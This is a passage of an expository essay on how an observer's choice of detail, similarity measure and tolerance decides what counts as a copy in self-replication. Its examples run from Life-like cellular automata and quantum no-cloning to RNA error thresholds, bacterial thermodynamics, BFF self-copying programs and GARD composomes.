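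HighLife has the same rules as Life, except that a dead cell also becomes live if it has six live neighbours. In HighLife, a figure of 12 live cells in a 5 × 5 square multiplies. After 12 steps there are two exact copies, each two cells away from the original position along a diagonal, in opposite directions. There are no copies during the steps in between. At step 6, for example, there are 34 live cells, but the starting figure does not occur among them.

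Each copy then sends out two more in the same way, and when two arrive at the same place they cancel each other. The number of copies therefore rises and falls:

| Step | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 84 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

An observer who looked only at steps 12, 24, 48, 96 and so on, doubling each time, would always find two copies and would conclude that the figure had reproduced once and stopped. Another who looked at steps 12, 36, 84 and 180 would find 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies. The figure satisfies Moore's criterion, but the first observer would never see evidence of this.

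Treating the whole 12-step cycle as the pattern recovers some of the missing copies. At step 30 the starting figure is absent, but two separate figures are each halfway through the cycle, so the observer can count two replicators. This does not work at step 18, because the two copies that appeared at step 12 are close enough to collide as they grow, and neither goes through its cycle undisturbed.

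### One run at two scales

A much larger pattern in the Game of Life, the 0E0P metacell, builds copies of itself to act as a single cell of another automaton. Its designer, Adam Goucher, describes it in cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018). Earlier metacells needed a machine at every position on the plane, even where the imitated cell was off, but the 0E0P metacell represents an "off" cell as empty space. According to LifeWiki's *Unit Cell*, the machine takes itself apart when its cell turns off, and neighbouring machines build a new one when a cell turns on.

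Each metacell receives a number from 0 to 7 from each of its four sides, where 0 means an empty neighbour. It looks up the four numbers in a table of 8⁴ = 4,096 entries to find its new state. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a copy in every empty neighbouring space, sends its new state to all four neighbours, and then destroys itself.

Goucher expected the spacing of the metacells to be the square root of their period. The forum discussion *Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell* (Anivec, 2024) gives a period of about 2³⁶ (68.7 billion) steps, so by Goucher's rule a metacell would be about 2¹⁸ (262,144) Life cells across.

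Goucher describes a run that starts with one metacell, which builds four copies and destroys itself. The four then build nine more, including one where the original was, for 13 in all. The four destroy themselves, then the outer eight do the same, leaving a single metacell in the middle. Someone who follows the Life cells can count 13 births and 13 deaths and can identify the survivor as a grandchild of the original, while someone who follows only the imitated automaton sees one cell that was on and is still on.

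The time of observation also matters. Another contributor to the discussion that Anivec started says the wait after the extra copies have gone lasts 112 × 2²⁹ steps, seven eighths of the period. An observer who checked occasionally would probably see the lone metacell and could miss the extra copies.

With a different table, patterns also reproduce at the larger scale. In *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*, Goucher told gameoflifemaniac that six metacells arranged as a six-cell starting figure for the HighLife replicator would be a genuine replicator in Life.

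| Run | Read in Life cells | Read in metacells |
|---|---|---|
| One metacell whose cell stays on | 13 births and 13 deaths of machines 262,144 cells across | One unchanged cell, no births |
| HighLife's 12-cell replicator, built from metacells | Machines build copies and destroy themselves, with a period of 2³⁶ steps | A figure five metacells across yields two copies in 12 HighLife steps |

At the larger scale, the replicator is about 1.3 million Life cells across, and its first copies take at least 825 billion Life steps to appear. Someone who knows the metacells' rule table can predict these copies without following any Life cells, because the description in metacells is a closed coarse-graining, meaning that the metacells' current states are enough to determine their next states.

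The genetic criterion would give different counts again. All the metacells in a run carry the same instructions, so an observer who required a new genotype for a new individual would count the lone metacell's 13 births as growth, even while watching the Life cells. The same observer would also have to count the two HighLife replicators as parts of one individual, and so would miss the reproduction at the larger scale.

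## The level of detail at which copies are compared

Two 0E0P metacells can match in every Life cell, and since a cell is the smallest unit of the grid, they then have no finer details that could differ. Physical objects never match so completely. Adams and Lipson cite the Pauli exclusion principle, under which no two electrons can share exactly the same state, and add that anything we can distinguish from the original is not completely identical to it.

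Adams and Lipson then consider how far to relax the requirement that a copy be completely identical to the original. If a copy needed only the same arrangement of molecules, dividing bacteria would still fail, and so would nearly all machines. Viruses would pass if they mutated less often, but it is unclear how the test would apply to a computer virus, which is more code than physical arrangement. Requiring only that a copy match a blueprint within given tolerances would admit machines. It would also admit the genetically identical young of animals that breed without mating, though biologists usually call that process reproduction, not replication. They end up treating exact replication as a limit that reproduction approaches as its variations shrink.

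### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that exact self-reproduction is contradictory. He described a machine by a function f, which gives the machine's product for each input. The range of a function is the set of everything it can produce. A car factory's range contains cars but no car factories. If a machine turns materials a into a machine exactly like itself, then f(a) = f, and f belongs to its own range. But defining a function requires first fixing its range, which here requires already having the function.

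Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, made the circle precise. In set theory a function is the set of its input–output pairs, and the pair (a, f) is itself a set, {{a}, {a, f}}. So if f(a) = f, then

f ∈ {a, f} ∈ (a, f) ∈ f,

where ∈ means "is a member of". The function is a member of a member of a member of itself. Many versions of set theory have an axiom, the axiom of restriction, that excludes such loops.

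S. G. Guttman replied in 1966 that the offspring need not be identical to its parent. If the parent's function is f* and the offspring's is f, then f*(a) = f, and no function has to be in its own range, however small the difference between f* and f. Löfgren found that the loop can still return. Suppose the offspring can do everything its parent can, and a little more. Since the parent can turn a into f, the offspring can too, so f(a) = f.

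Guttman's reply also has trouble with endless lineages. If every generation differs from the one before, so that f₁ produces f₂, f₂ produces f₃, and so on, then no function contains itself. But f₁ contains a pair that contains f₂, which contains a pair that contains f₃, and this continues without end. The axiom of restriction excludes such endless descents as well as loops, so small differences between generations avoid the problem only if the lineage eventually stops.

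Löfgren answered by separating two meanings of "self-reproduction". A dividing cell needs materials and surroundings that it did not make, and von Neumann's machine needs a supply of parts. Löfgren called this second-level reproduction and noted that it raises no logical difficulty. He reserved "complete self-reproduction" for a process that relies on nothing produced or explained elsewhere. Without the axiom of restriction, standard set theory cannot prove that a completely self-reproducing function exists, but assuming that one does creates no contradiction unless the theory already had one. Rosen had mistaken a question that ordinary mathematics leaves open for an inconsistency.

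Löfgren's simplest example of complete self-reproduction is an object π for which π = {π}, a set whose only member is itself. This is consistent, but it is a strange model of reproduction because it starts and ends with the same single object. Rosen's equation f(a) = f has the same defect, because it equates the product with the machine, whereas a machine that reproduces makes a second one. Adams and Lipson observe that Rosen left out the different places and times that distinguish a parent from its offspring. Once an observer includes these, there are two machines with one pattern of behaviour, and the function describes the kind to which both belong. The machine's output is then another object of that kind, so no function has to contain itself.

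### Copying quantum states

If an observer compares two systems by their complete quantum states, physics limits what any machine can copy. The simplest quantum system is a qubit. It has two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, that a measurement can tell apart without error, and it can also be in combinations of them called superpositions. Suppose a machine copies the state of one qubit onto a second that starts as |0⟩. It must do this:

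|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum dynamics is linear, so a combination of inputs leads to the same combination of outputs. Leaving out the constants that keep probabilities equal to 1, the machine must therefore take

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩.

But two copies of the superposition would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩.

The no-cloning theorem says that no machine can copy every state of a qubit. A machine can still perfectly copy |0⟩ and |1⟩, or any other set of states that a measurement can tell apart without error.

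The theorem leaves open whether a quantum version of von Neumann's constructor could build every possible quantum state, given the right program. Pati and Braunstein (2003), in *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor*, proved that no such machine can work reliably with finite resources. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, explains why. The machine must copy its programs as well as carry them out, so programs for different states have to be perfectly distinguishable. There are infinitely many states to build, but a finite system has only a finite number of perfectly distinguishable states (eight for three qubits, for example).

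Marletto replies that the proof is about a machine unlike any organism. Cells do not construct every possible object, and a parent cell only has to produce another cell of the same kind; the offspring does not have to be in the parent's quantum state.

### Wigner's argument

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked whether the laws of quantum mechanics are likely to let anything reproduce. Suppose an organism has d perfectly distinguishable states and the waste left over from reproduction has r. Describing the organism's quantum state takes d numbers, describing the waste takes r, and describing the food takes d × r, because the food has to supply both a new organism and the waste. Reproduction must end with two organisms in the same state, plus waste. That outcome has d × d × r components, and each gives an equation that the numbers must satisfy.

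With d = r = 100, there are a million equations but only 10,200 unknowns. For an interaction chosen at random, such equations almost certainly have no solution. Much the same holds if the offspring only has to be in one of many living states. Marletto explains that the proportion of interactions that permit reproduction shrinks towards zero as the living states become a smaller fraction of all the states the matter could be in. Wigner concluded that reproduction is infinitely unlikely unless the laws are "tailored" to allow it, and suggested that physics would need additional "biotonic" laws.

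Wigner knew that his derivation was not rigorous. It assumes that the interaction in a complicated system is effectively random, with no structure that matters for reproduction. Chemistry has such structure, since the same few forces act between all atoms and the bases of DNA pair in the same way anywhere in a genome. Marletto adds that Wigner's reasoning would also rule out every other specialised construction, including a car factory. An interaction can be extremely unusual among all mathematically possible ones without containing the design of any organism or car.

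Wigner also fixed in advance how to divide the system into parent, raw material and waste. According to Marletto, a theorem that the mathematical physicist John Baez proved in 1989 states that if we may choose the division afterwards, almost every interaction replicates some single quantum state, given one specific initial state. The same law can therefore permit replication under one division of the system and not under another. Marletto does not think this refutes Wigner, because the required initial state is as rare among initial states as Wigner's interactions are among interactions. She also considers the replication of a single state too strict a model of life, since it does not allow for evolution.

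### Copying a recipe and rebuilding the rest

Marletto's own answer to Wigner uses constructor theory, an approach to physics that she and David Deutsch have developed. It expresses laws as statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. In this theory, an attribute, such as being a bacterium, is a set of states. An offspring has the attribute if it is in any of those states, so the definition of reproduction already contains a coarse-graining.

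Her organism resembles von Neumann's machine. It has a replicator, which holds a recipe, and a vehicle, which does the copying and building. In the quantum version the recipe is a row of qubits. The vehicle copies each one onto a blank qubit with a standard operation that flips the blank if the original is |1⟩. This is the same machine as in the no-cloning proof. It cannot clone superpositions, but it does not need to, because recipes for different organisms are perfectly distinguishable. The vehicle then follows the recipe to build a new vehicle out of simple materials. The new vehicle can be in any of the many states that count as a working vehicle of the right type. An observer would therefore find an exact copy when comparing the recipes symbol by symbol, but not when comparing the two vehicles' quantum states.

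Marletto also argues that accurate self-reproduction has to work this way under what she calls no-design laws. Under these laws, simple raw materials can do only simple things, with limited accuracy, and can never assemble a bacterium by themselves. A recipe must therefore specify the order of the simple steps. Every machine wears out, so the organism has to renew the recipe before that happens. Because neither the laws nor the raw materials contain the design, the organism can make a new recipe only by copying the old one a piece at a time, without regard to its meaning.

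The pieces must also be digital, with gaps between the permitted values. If a symbol could take any value from 0 to 1 and a copy came out as 0.93, nothing would show whether this was a damaged 1 or a correct 0.93. If only 0 and 1 are permitted, 0.93 is clearly a damaged 1, and the vehicle can repair it. For the same reason, Marletto denies that a scanner could accurately reproduce a bacterium by recording it point by point. Without the knowledge in a recipe, nothing would determine which details were errors. Errors in building a vehicle matter less, because the next vehicle is built from the recipe and does not inherit them.

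This shows that accurate self-reproduction is possible under such laws, but Wigner's claim was about how likely it is. Marletto deliberately leaves probabilities aside and relies on natural selection to explain how accurate reproducers could arise. Natural selection can begin with copiers as crude as short strands of RNA. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) proposes experiments to test her claim that life persists because matter carries knowledge of this kind, but acknowledges that they would not test constructor theory as a whole.

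### How accurate copying has to be

Marletto warns that an organism that copied itself without a recipe would suffer an "error catastrophe", in which mistakes accumulate faster than anything removes them. Short strands of RNA also lack error correction, so they can preserve sequences only up to a limited length. This limit, called Eigen's error threshold after the chemist Manfred Eigen, follows from a short calculation.

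Suppose an RNA molecule has L bases and each base has a probability q of being correct in the copy. The whole copy is then correct with probability q^L. Let one sequence, the master type, make σ copies in the time that any other sequence makes one. If x is the master's share of the population, its share after one round of copying is

x′ = σq^L x / (σx + 1 − x).

The top line counts exact copies of the master and the bottom line counts all copies. The formula ignores the rare mutations that turn another sequence into the master. While the master is rare, the bottom line is close to 1, so its share grows only if σq^L is greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln q is close to 1 − q when q is close to 1, gives the maximum length:

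L_max ≈ ln σ / (1 − q).

If the master sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its rivals and each base is copied with 99% accuracy, the limit on its length is about 230 bases. A population that starts with only a longer master sequence will lose it, despite its tenfold advantage.

This calculation treats every mutation as the end of the master type. But some mutations are neutral, meaning that the molecule works as well as before. If λ is the share of mutations that are neutral, then copying a base preserves the function with probability q + λ(1 − q), which is the same as 1 − (1 − q)(1 − λ). Putting this in place of q gives a threshold for the function instead of the sequence:

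L_max ≈ ln σ / ((1 − q)(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.5, the limit doubles to about 460 bases. Setting x′ equal to x also gives the share at which the population settles. The table uses σ = 10 and q = 0.99, and rounds to whole percentages.

| Length in bases | Share of the fast type if no mutations are neutral | Share of working molecules if half are neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 56% |
| 200 | 4% | 30% |
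| 300 | 0% | 14% |
| 400 | 0% | 4% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns describe different populations, but even within the second, the level of detail determines whether the lineage appears to survive. If all the working molecules of 100 bases start with the same sequence, that sequence's share of the working molecules falls each round to about 60% of its previous value, because new neutral variants join them and reproduce equally fast. After ten rounds its share is below 1%. An observer looking for the original sequence reports that the lineage has nearly died out, while one who tests whether molecules still work finds that the working molecules remain steady at more than half the population.

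Both reports are correct, but only the one about function shows whether selection is maintaining anything. Every working molecule has the tenfold advantage, so selection preserves the working molecules as a class but not any particular sequence among them. λ depends on the chemistry of the molecule, so an observer cannot raise it by overlooking more differences. The formula simplifies that chemistry by giving λ the same value for every working sequence. In real RNA, a mutation that breaks a base pair can do harm, and a second mutation at the partner base can then repair it.

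### One cell, two cells and heat

The physicist Jeremy England estimated how much heat a bacterium must release to reproduce by coarse-graining states into numbers of cells. His 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, begins from the fact that nothing at the level of atoms distinguishes a bacterium from the sugar it eats. He imagines showing a microbiologist every possible microstate (a complete specification of the particles) of a flask of broth and asking how many live, healthy *E. coli* each one contains. Some of the microbiologist's criteria may be qualitative, but the microbiologist assigns every microstate a definite number.

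The preprint of *Statistical physics of self-replication* calls self-replication "something that happens relative to an observer". The published version (England, 2013) calls it "only visible once an observer decides how to classify the 'self'". The later wording is more careful, since a bacterium gives off the same heat whether or not anyone has classified it.

Let class I contain the microstates with exactly one growing bacterium at the start of its division cycle, and class II those with exactly two. For any two microstates, the probability of going from the first to the second, divided by the probability of the reverse, is e^(Q/kT). Here Q is the heat released on the way, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. England averages this relation over all the paths from class I to class II. If s is the entropy produced along one path, in units of k, then

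P(II → I) / P(I → II) = average of e^(−s).

The average of e^(−s) is never less than e raised to minus the average of s. Taking logarithms gives

average of s ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

The entropy on the left includes the heat released and the change in the disorder of the flask's contents. If one cell became two with probability 0.9, and two became one with probability 0.009, the process would have to produce at least ln 100, or about 4.6, units of entropy. The classes determine both probabilities on the right and which paths are averaged on the left.

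No one has seen a bacterium turn back into its food, so England estimated the reverse probability for *E. coli*. He assumed that this reversal is less likely than the spontaneous breaking of every peptide bond, the link between the building blocks of proteins. A cell contains about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each lasting around 600 years, and divides in 20 minutes. While one cell disintegrated, the other would keep growing, so the most likely way back to a single cell is for that second cell to divide early and for one of its daughters to disintegrate too. This gives a bound of about 6.7 × 10¹⁰, or 42 units per peptide bond. The measured heat is 220 units per bond, and England puts the fall in the flask's internal entropy at no more than 10. He concludes that the cell releases less than six times the minimum heat. The preprint, which used a simpler model of how a cell falls apart, gave a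 bound of 75 units per bond and a ratio of less than three.

In the published paper's extreme example of redrawing the classes, both contain every microstate, so each probability is 1 and the bound becomes zero, which is the second law of thermodynamics. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, considers a less drastic change. A bacterium that dies in the ordinary way leaves waste rather than turning back into fresh broth. If "one cell" means one cell plus a fixed amount of waste, a flask with one live cell and one dead one does not count as one cell. If the amount of waste may vary, the flask does count, and so ordinary deaths count as going from two cells back to one. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and −ln(0.0005) is about 7.6.

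| Microstates in class I | What counts as going back | Minimum entropy produced |
|---|---|---|
| All microstates, as in class II | Any change, or none | 0 |
| One live cell, fixed waste | A cell turns back into its food | About 6.7 × 10¹⁰, on England's estimate |
| One live cell, any waste | Ordinary death as well | About 7.6 |

The bacterium produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units of entropy in every case, so all three bounds are true. But the last bound is more than 40 billion times smaller than the real figure, and smaller even than the roughly 20 units that a cell releases by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. Kolchinsky explains that the bound becomes loose when a class combines paths that produce very different amounts of entropy, such as reproduction run backwards and ordinary death. He also questions the estimate in the middle row, because a cell's return to its ingredients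 and the breaking of all its peptide bonds are both so improbable that it is hard to judge by intuition which is less likely.

In one of England's own examples, the result depends on what the classes include. An RNA molecule that copies itself once an hour and takes about four years to decay must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so by the same calculation it would have to release 16, more than the reaction can provide. Yet the DNA in cells copies at about 1,000 base pairs per second. The calculation was for DNA alone in water. In a cell, a copying enzyme clamps onto the strand, and the strand breaks down much more readily with the enzyme attached, so the classes have to include the enzyme.

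Kolchinsky disputes the RNA figure too, because England used the rate at which water breaks the strand, which is not the reverse of copying. The reverse reaction consumes pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and can remove a base in about a minute when pyrophosphate is plentiful.

The general bound does not require a microbiologist to define the classes. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's relation again using classes built from metastable states, which are long-lasting conditions that the methods of equilibrium physics can define. Kolchinsky rejects the usual reading of the bound as a law about populations. In that reading, the entropy produced must be at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which each turns back into its ingredients.

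Suppose a molecule X can make another X out of an ingredient A (X + A → 2X) and can also turn back into A by itself. Both reactions are reversible and convert between the same two substances. Thermodynamics therefore requires the rate of copying, divided by the rate of its reverse, to equal the rate at which A turns into X unaided, divided by the rate at which X decays into A. If most molecules of X disappear by decaying into A, then most new ones form from A without the help of an existing X, and an observer who counted them as offspring would be wrong about where they came from.

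## Which similarities count and how much difference is allowed

In Kolchinsky's reaction every molecule of X has the same chemical structure, so an observer can be wrong about where a molecule came from but not about whether it is an X. Bacteria, programs and clumps of cells match their parents in some ways and differ in others. Choosing a level of detail hides some of these differences, but the observer still has to decide which of the remaining ones matter and how large they can be before something no longer counts as a copy.

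### Similar in what respect

Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argues that calling two things similar is uninformative unless we specify how they are similar. A small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", yet "a" and "A" are the same letter. Counting holes doesn't reliably identify letters either, because a carelessly written B with one open loop has a single hole, like an O. Goodman suspects that the best anyone can say is that all a's are alike in being a's, which is circular.

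He applies the same reasoning to events. Two performances are of the same symphony if both follow the score, however different they sound. Whether a second laboratory run repeats the first experiment depends on the theory being tested. If someone swats a fly and is told "Do that again", the request could mean swatting another fly or making the same movements.

Goodman thinks relativity is a bigger problem for similarity than for motion. Adding a frame of reference to "the train is moving" completes the statement. Adding a respect to "these two bacteria are similar" gives something like "these two bacteria are similar in carrying the same gene", which means only that both carry the gene, so the word "similar" is redundant.

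Often several respects matter at once, and someone has to weigh them. Goodman imagines three glasses, the first holding water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both are safe to drink.

Even a clear rule for comparing two things may fail to sort a larger number into kinds. In Goodman's example, one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, an observer who finds that every pair in a brood shares some trait can't conclude that all its members share one.

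### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that an observer cannot avoid choosing respects by counting all of them and calling two things similar if they match in many. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, quotes Watanabe's explanation that the theorem has this name because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

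The proof is by counting. Take N objects, and treat two predicates as the same if they are true of exactly the same objects. A predicate is then a yes or no for each object, so there are 2^N predicates. A predicate true of two given objects must have a yes for both, but can have either answer for each of the other N − 2 objects, so there are 2^(N−2) such predicates. This number is the same whichever two objects we pick.

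For a parent (P), its offspring (O), a stone (S) and a cloud (C), there are 16 predicates, and each pair of objects shares four of them. The table shows which objects each shared predicate is true of.

| Pair | Shared predicates |
|---|---|
| Parent and offspring | PO, POS, POC, POSC |
| Parent and stone | PS, POS, PSC, POSC |
| Stone and cloud | SC, PSC, OSC, POSC |

Counting differences doesn't help either, since any two of the four objects disagree on exactly eight predicates. Goodman gives the same count of shared properties but leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing, so he has 2^N − 1 properties in total.

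Many of these predicates look artificial. PS, for example, is true only of the parent and the stone. Blumson argues that the problem remains for many theories on which only some predicates stand for genuine properties. One is David Armstrong's, which has no negative or disjunctive properties ("not red", "red or square"). On Blumson's reading, it leaves each object with at most one property, so any two different objects resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

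Suppose PO is the predicate "contains DNA", and an observer gives it a weight of 10 and every other predicate a weight of 1. The parent then scores 13 with its offspring, 4 with the stone and 4 with the cloud. If the observer gives the weight of 10 to PS instead, the parent scores 13 with the stone and 4 with its offspring.

Coarse-graining also weights predicates. A description that puts parent and offspring in one class gives zero weight to the eight predicates that separate them. Of the remaining eight, parent and offspring share four, and parent and stone share two.

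The theorem therefore shows that a useful measure of similarity has to weight features, but not that all weightings are equally good. It assumes that every predicate has the same weight, and doesn't address which predicates help anyone to explain or predict. If the parent grows in sugar solution, an observer has some reason to expect the same of the other thing that contains DNA, and none to expect it of the stone. Goodman replies that importance changes with "every shift of context and interest". Psychologists have found something similar in people's judgements. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin's 1985 conclusion that the weight of a feature varies with the context and the task. But a weighting may still be right or wrong for a given task, such as a thirsty person's choice among the three glasses.

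### When the cut-off makes no difference

An observer who has a measure of difference must still set a tolerance. Sometimes its exact value hardly matters. Suppose two observers each measure how much eight candidates differ from a parent. The first gets 1, 2, 2, 3, 40, 42, 45 and 50, and the second gets 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47.

| Tolerance | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first observer counts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
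| Copies the second observer counts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The first observer's count doesn't change because no candidate differs from the parent by more than 3 but less than 40. That gap is a fact about the candidates and doesn't depend on the tolerance. The second observer finds no such gap, so each count depends at least as much on the tolerance as on the candidates. A count that stays the same over a wide range of tolerances is evidence that the copies form a real cluster.

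A verdict's stability across cut-offs doesn't prove it right, because the gap between scores may come from the choice of measure. In the example with a weight of 10 on PS, the stone scores 13 with the parent and everything else scores 4, so any cut-off from 5 to 13 gives the absurd verdict that the stone is the parent's only copy. Stability counts for more if the observer had a reason to choose the measure before seeing the result, or if several measures agree. Goodman allows something like this for colours and musical pitches. If many laboratory methods arrange them in nearly the same order, that order has a good claim to be the standard, at least under laboratory conditions.

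There may also be more than one gap. If the differences are 1, 2, 20, 21 and 90, the number of copies is two for any tolerance from 2 to 19, and four for any from 21 to 89. The candidates might be two close relatives, two more distant relatives and a stranger, and the observer could not decide which of them to call copies from the stability of the count alone.

### A score for programs that copy themselves

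In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) had to choose a tolerance to search for self-replicating programs. BFF is a dialect of the very small programming language Brainfuck. A BFF soup consists of random 64-byte programs. The system repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, and puts the two halves back in the soup. Programs can overwrite any part of the joined string, so one half may copy itself onto the other.

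Researchers had previously recognised self-replicators in BFF by waiting for them to take over the soup, which then compresses to a much smaller size. Knierim and colleagues use a detector that tests one program at a time:

1. It puts the program in the first half of a 128-byte tape and random bytes in the second half, and runs the tape.
2. It moves the contents of the second half into the first half, fills the second half with new random bytes, and runs the tape again. It continues until there have been five runs.
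3. It carries out this chain of runs nine times with different random bytes, which leaves nine final tapes.
4. In the first halves, it counts the positions at which at least three tapes match the original program. In the second halves, it counts the positions at which at least three tapes agree with each other. The lower count is the program's score, from 0 to 64.

For a self-replicator, the first halves of the final tapes hold the fourth generation of copies and the second halves hold the fifth. The number of runs is odd so that the detector can compare the original with the fourth generation. This allows it to accept programs that invert themselves each time they copy, which match the original only in every second generation. It rejects programs that copy themselves to a different position on the tape, because it compares the tapes byte by byte at matching positions.

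Knierim and colleagues count a program as a self-replicator if it scores at least 48 out of 64. They don't require 64 because many self-replicators have bytes that never run and don't need to be copied. They call 48 "somewhat arbitrary", but report that their results do not change significantly for cut-offs of about 20 or more. This presumably does not hold all the way up to 64, since they say exact copying often does not happen.

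Chance alone would not produce a score of 20. A random byte has 256 possible values, so the probability that at least three of nine random bytes match the original is about 5 in a million at each position, and pure noise will almost always score 0. The results are stable when the cut-off moves between 20 and 48, which suggests that few programs score in that range and that programs in this system mostly either copy themselves well or hardly at all.

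The soup produced its first self-replicator after an average of 5 million tested programs, while random strings took 29 million. When half the bytes came from a group containing the language's instructions and the number 64, random strings took only 94,000. Knierim and colleagues' main conclusion is that interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find self-replicators. This conclusion would be much weaker if it held only for a cut-off of 48.

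One program gets a high score but eventually destroys itself. It alternates the bytes 128 and 130, except for a four-byte copying routine near the beginning. Each time it runs, it writes a copy of itself shifted two places along. The alternating bytes look the same after this shift, so the copy differs from the original only at the four places where the routine was and the four where it is now, and the other 56 bytes match. After enough generations, the routine wraps round to the front of the tape and breaks. Every cut-off from 20 to 56 would accept this program, so checking that the results stay the same across those cut-offs would not reveal the eventual failure, but a longer chain of runs would.

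The older test, which checks whether a program takes over the soup, can disagree with the detector. Knierim and colleagues defined a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that had not been copied together before, then blocked mergers that built on too many earlier ones. An observer waiting for a takeover would have concluded that these soups produced no self-replicators, whereas the detector found self-replicators that appeared but failed to spread. No choice of cut-off would make the two tests agree, because the older one registers only self-replicators that spread.

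### Assemblies with similar ingredients

For programs, the observer can compare bytes position by position. Some researchers on the origin of life study clumps of molecules that have no sequence to compare. Segré, Ben-Eli and Lancet (2000), in *Compositional genomes*, proposed that such clumps could pass on their composition, meaning how many molecules of each type they contain. In their model, called GARD, a clump takes in molecules from its surroundings until it reaches a certain size, and then splits at random. If nᵢ is the number of molecules of type i in a clump of N molecules, then

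dnᵢ/dt = (kᵢρᵢN − k₋ᵢnᵢ)(1 + (1/N) Σⱼ βᵢⱼnⱼ).

The first bracket is the rate at which molecules of type i join the clump, given their concentration ρᵢ outside, minus the rate at which they leave. The second is how much the molecules already inside speed this up, where βᵢⱼ is the effect of type j on type i. A clump whose members mostly speed up one another's joining can keep the same proportions as it grows. Segré and Lancet's group calls such a composition a composome.

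To compare two clumps, they treat the numbers of molecules as vectors p and q and calculate

H = p · q / (|p||q|).

H is 1 if two clumps contain the same types of molecule in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no type in common. Using H means choosing to ignore size, so a clump can perfectly match one twice its size. It also means treating all types of molecule as equally different, so replacing every molecule with a slightly longer version of itself reduces H to 0.

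The observer then has to decide how high H must be for a daughter to count as a copy. Suppose a clump has four molecules of type A and two of type B, and splits at random into two groups of three. In 60% of cases, both daughters have two A's and one B, the same proportions as the parent. In the other 40%, one daughter has three A's and the other has one A and two B's.

| Daughter | H with the parent | Cut-off 0.75 | Cut-off 0.85 | Cut-off 0.95 |
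|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A, one B | 1.00 | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Three A | 0.89 | Copy | Copy | Not a copy |
| One A, two B | 0.80 | Copy | Not a copy | Not a copy |
| Average number of copies per split | | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

For a clump this small, the verdict changes with each step in the cut-off.

In their critique *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios* (2010), Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos avoid choosing a cut-off by asking whether selection can preserve a composition. They took ten types of molecule and clumps that grow from three molecules to six before splitting, which gives 220 possible starting compositions. Then they calculated how often each composition produces each of the others. In the model of RNA behind Eigen's error threshold, copies with more errors are less common. The clumps don't follow this pattern, and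 the most common composition arises more often from some other compositions than from itself.

Vasas and colleagues then chose a target composition and made clumps grow faster the more they resembled it. A target that ranked 196th out of 220 became 20.6% more common but stayed near the bottom. One that ranked fifth became 3.6% more common, and the order of the top 24 did not change. In a larger simulation with 100 types of molecule and 1,500 clumps, selection again made almost no difference. They conclude that composition is copied too inaccurately for selection to maintain a fitter type.

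Their table counts a daughter as a copy only if it has exactly the parent's starting composition, but they note that the 20 most common compositions are fairly similar to one another. If an observer treated these as one kind, some of the "mutations" would become copies, just as neutral mutations do when an observer compares RNA molecules by function. In *Systems protobiology*, Lancet, Zidovetzki and Markovitch (2018) do group similar composomes into "compotypes". They say that different composomes come to dominate when the surrounding chemicals change, and that this refutes the claim that GARD clumps cannot evolve. Vasas and colleagues had already argued in 2010 that any reaction network shifts when its surroundings change, and that this is not the same as adapting by natural selection.

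According to *Twenty Years of "Lipid World"*, Lancet's group also found that clumps respond better to selection when their molecules mainly help other types to join, rather than their own. But the paper calls it an open question whether composition alone could support evolution that builds on past accidents. In *Evolution before genes* (Vasas, Fernando and colleagues, 2012), the critics themselves propose a way for chemical networks to evolve without copying from a template. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* suggests that the two sides may disagree because neither has explored enough of the models' possible settings.

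Whether composomes form a stable cluster depends on what the observer compares. Lancet and colleagues follow one line of descent and find long stretches, often several dozen splits, in which H stays high, separated by quick changes. A range of cut-offs should pick out roughly the same stretches. But the large simulation of Vasas and colleagues gives only weak evidence for a single kind, because clumps alive at the same time had an average pairwise H of about 0.46, and 5% of chance pairings exceed 0.416. The stretches also nearly vanish if the values of β come from a normal distribution instead of a log-normal one, which includes a few very large values, and they vanish if the clumps grow much larger than the number of types of molecule. The verdict may therefore depend on the chemistry even if it doesn't depend on the exact cut-off.

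Even a sharp cluster would not resolve the critics' main objection. If the values of β drive many different clumps towards the same composition, daughters will resemble their parents without having inherited much from them.

### Clusters of frog cells

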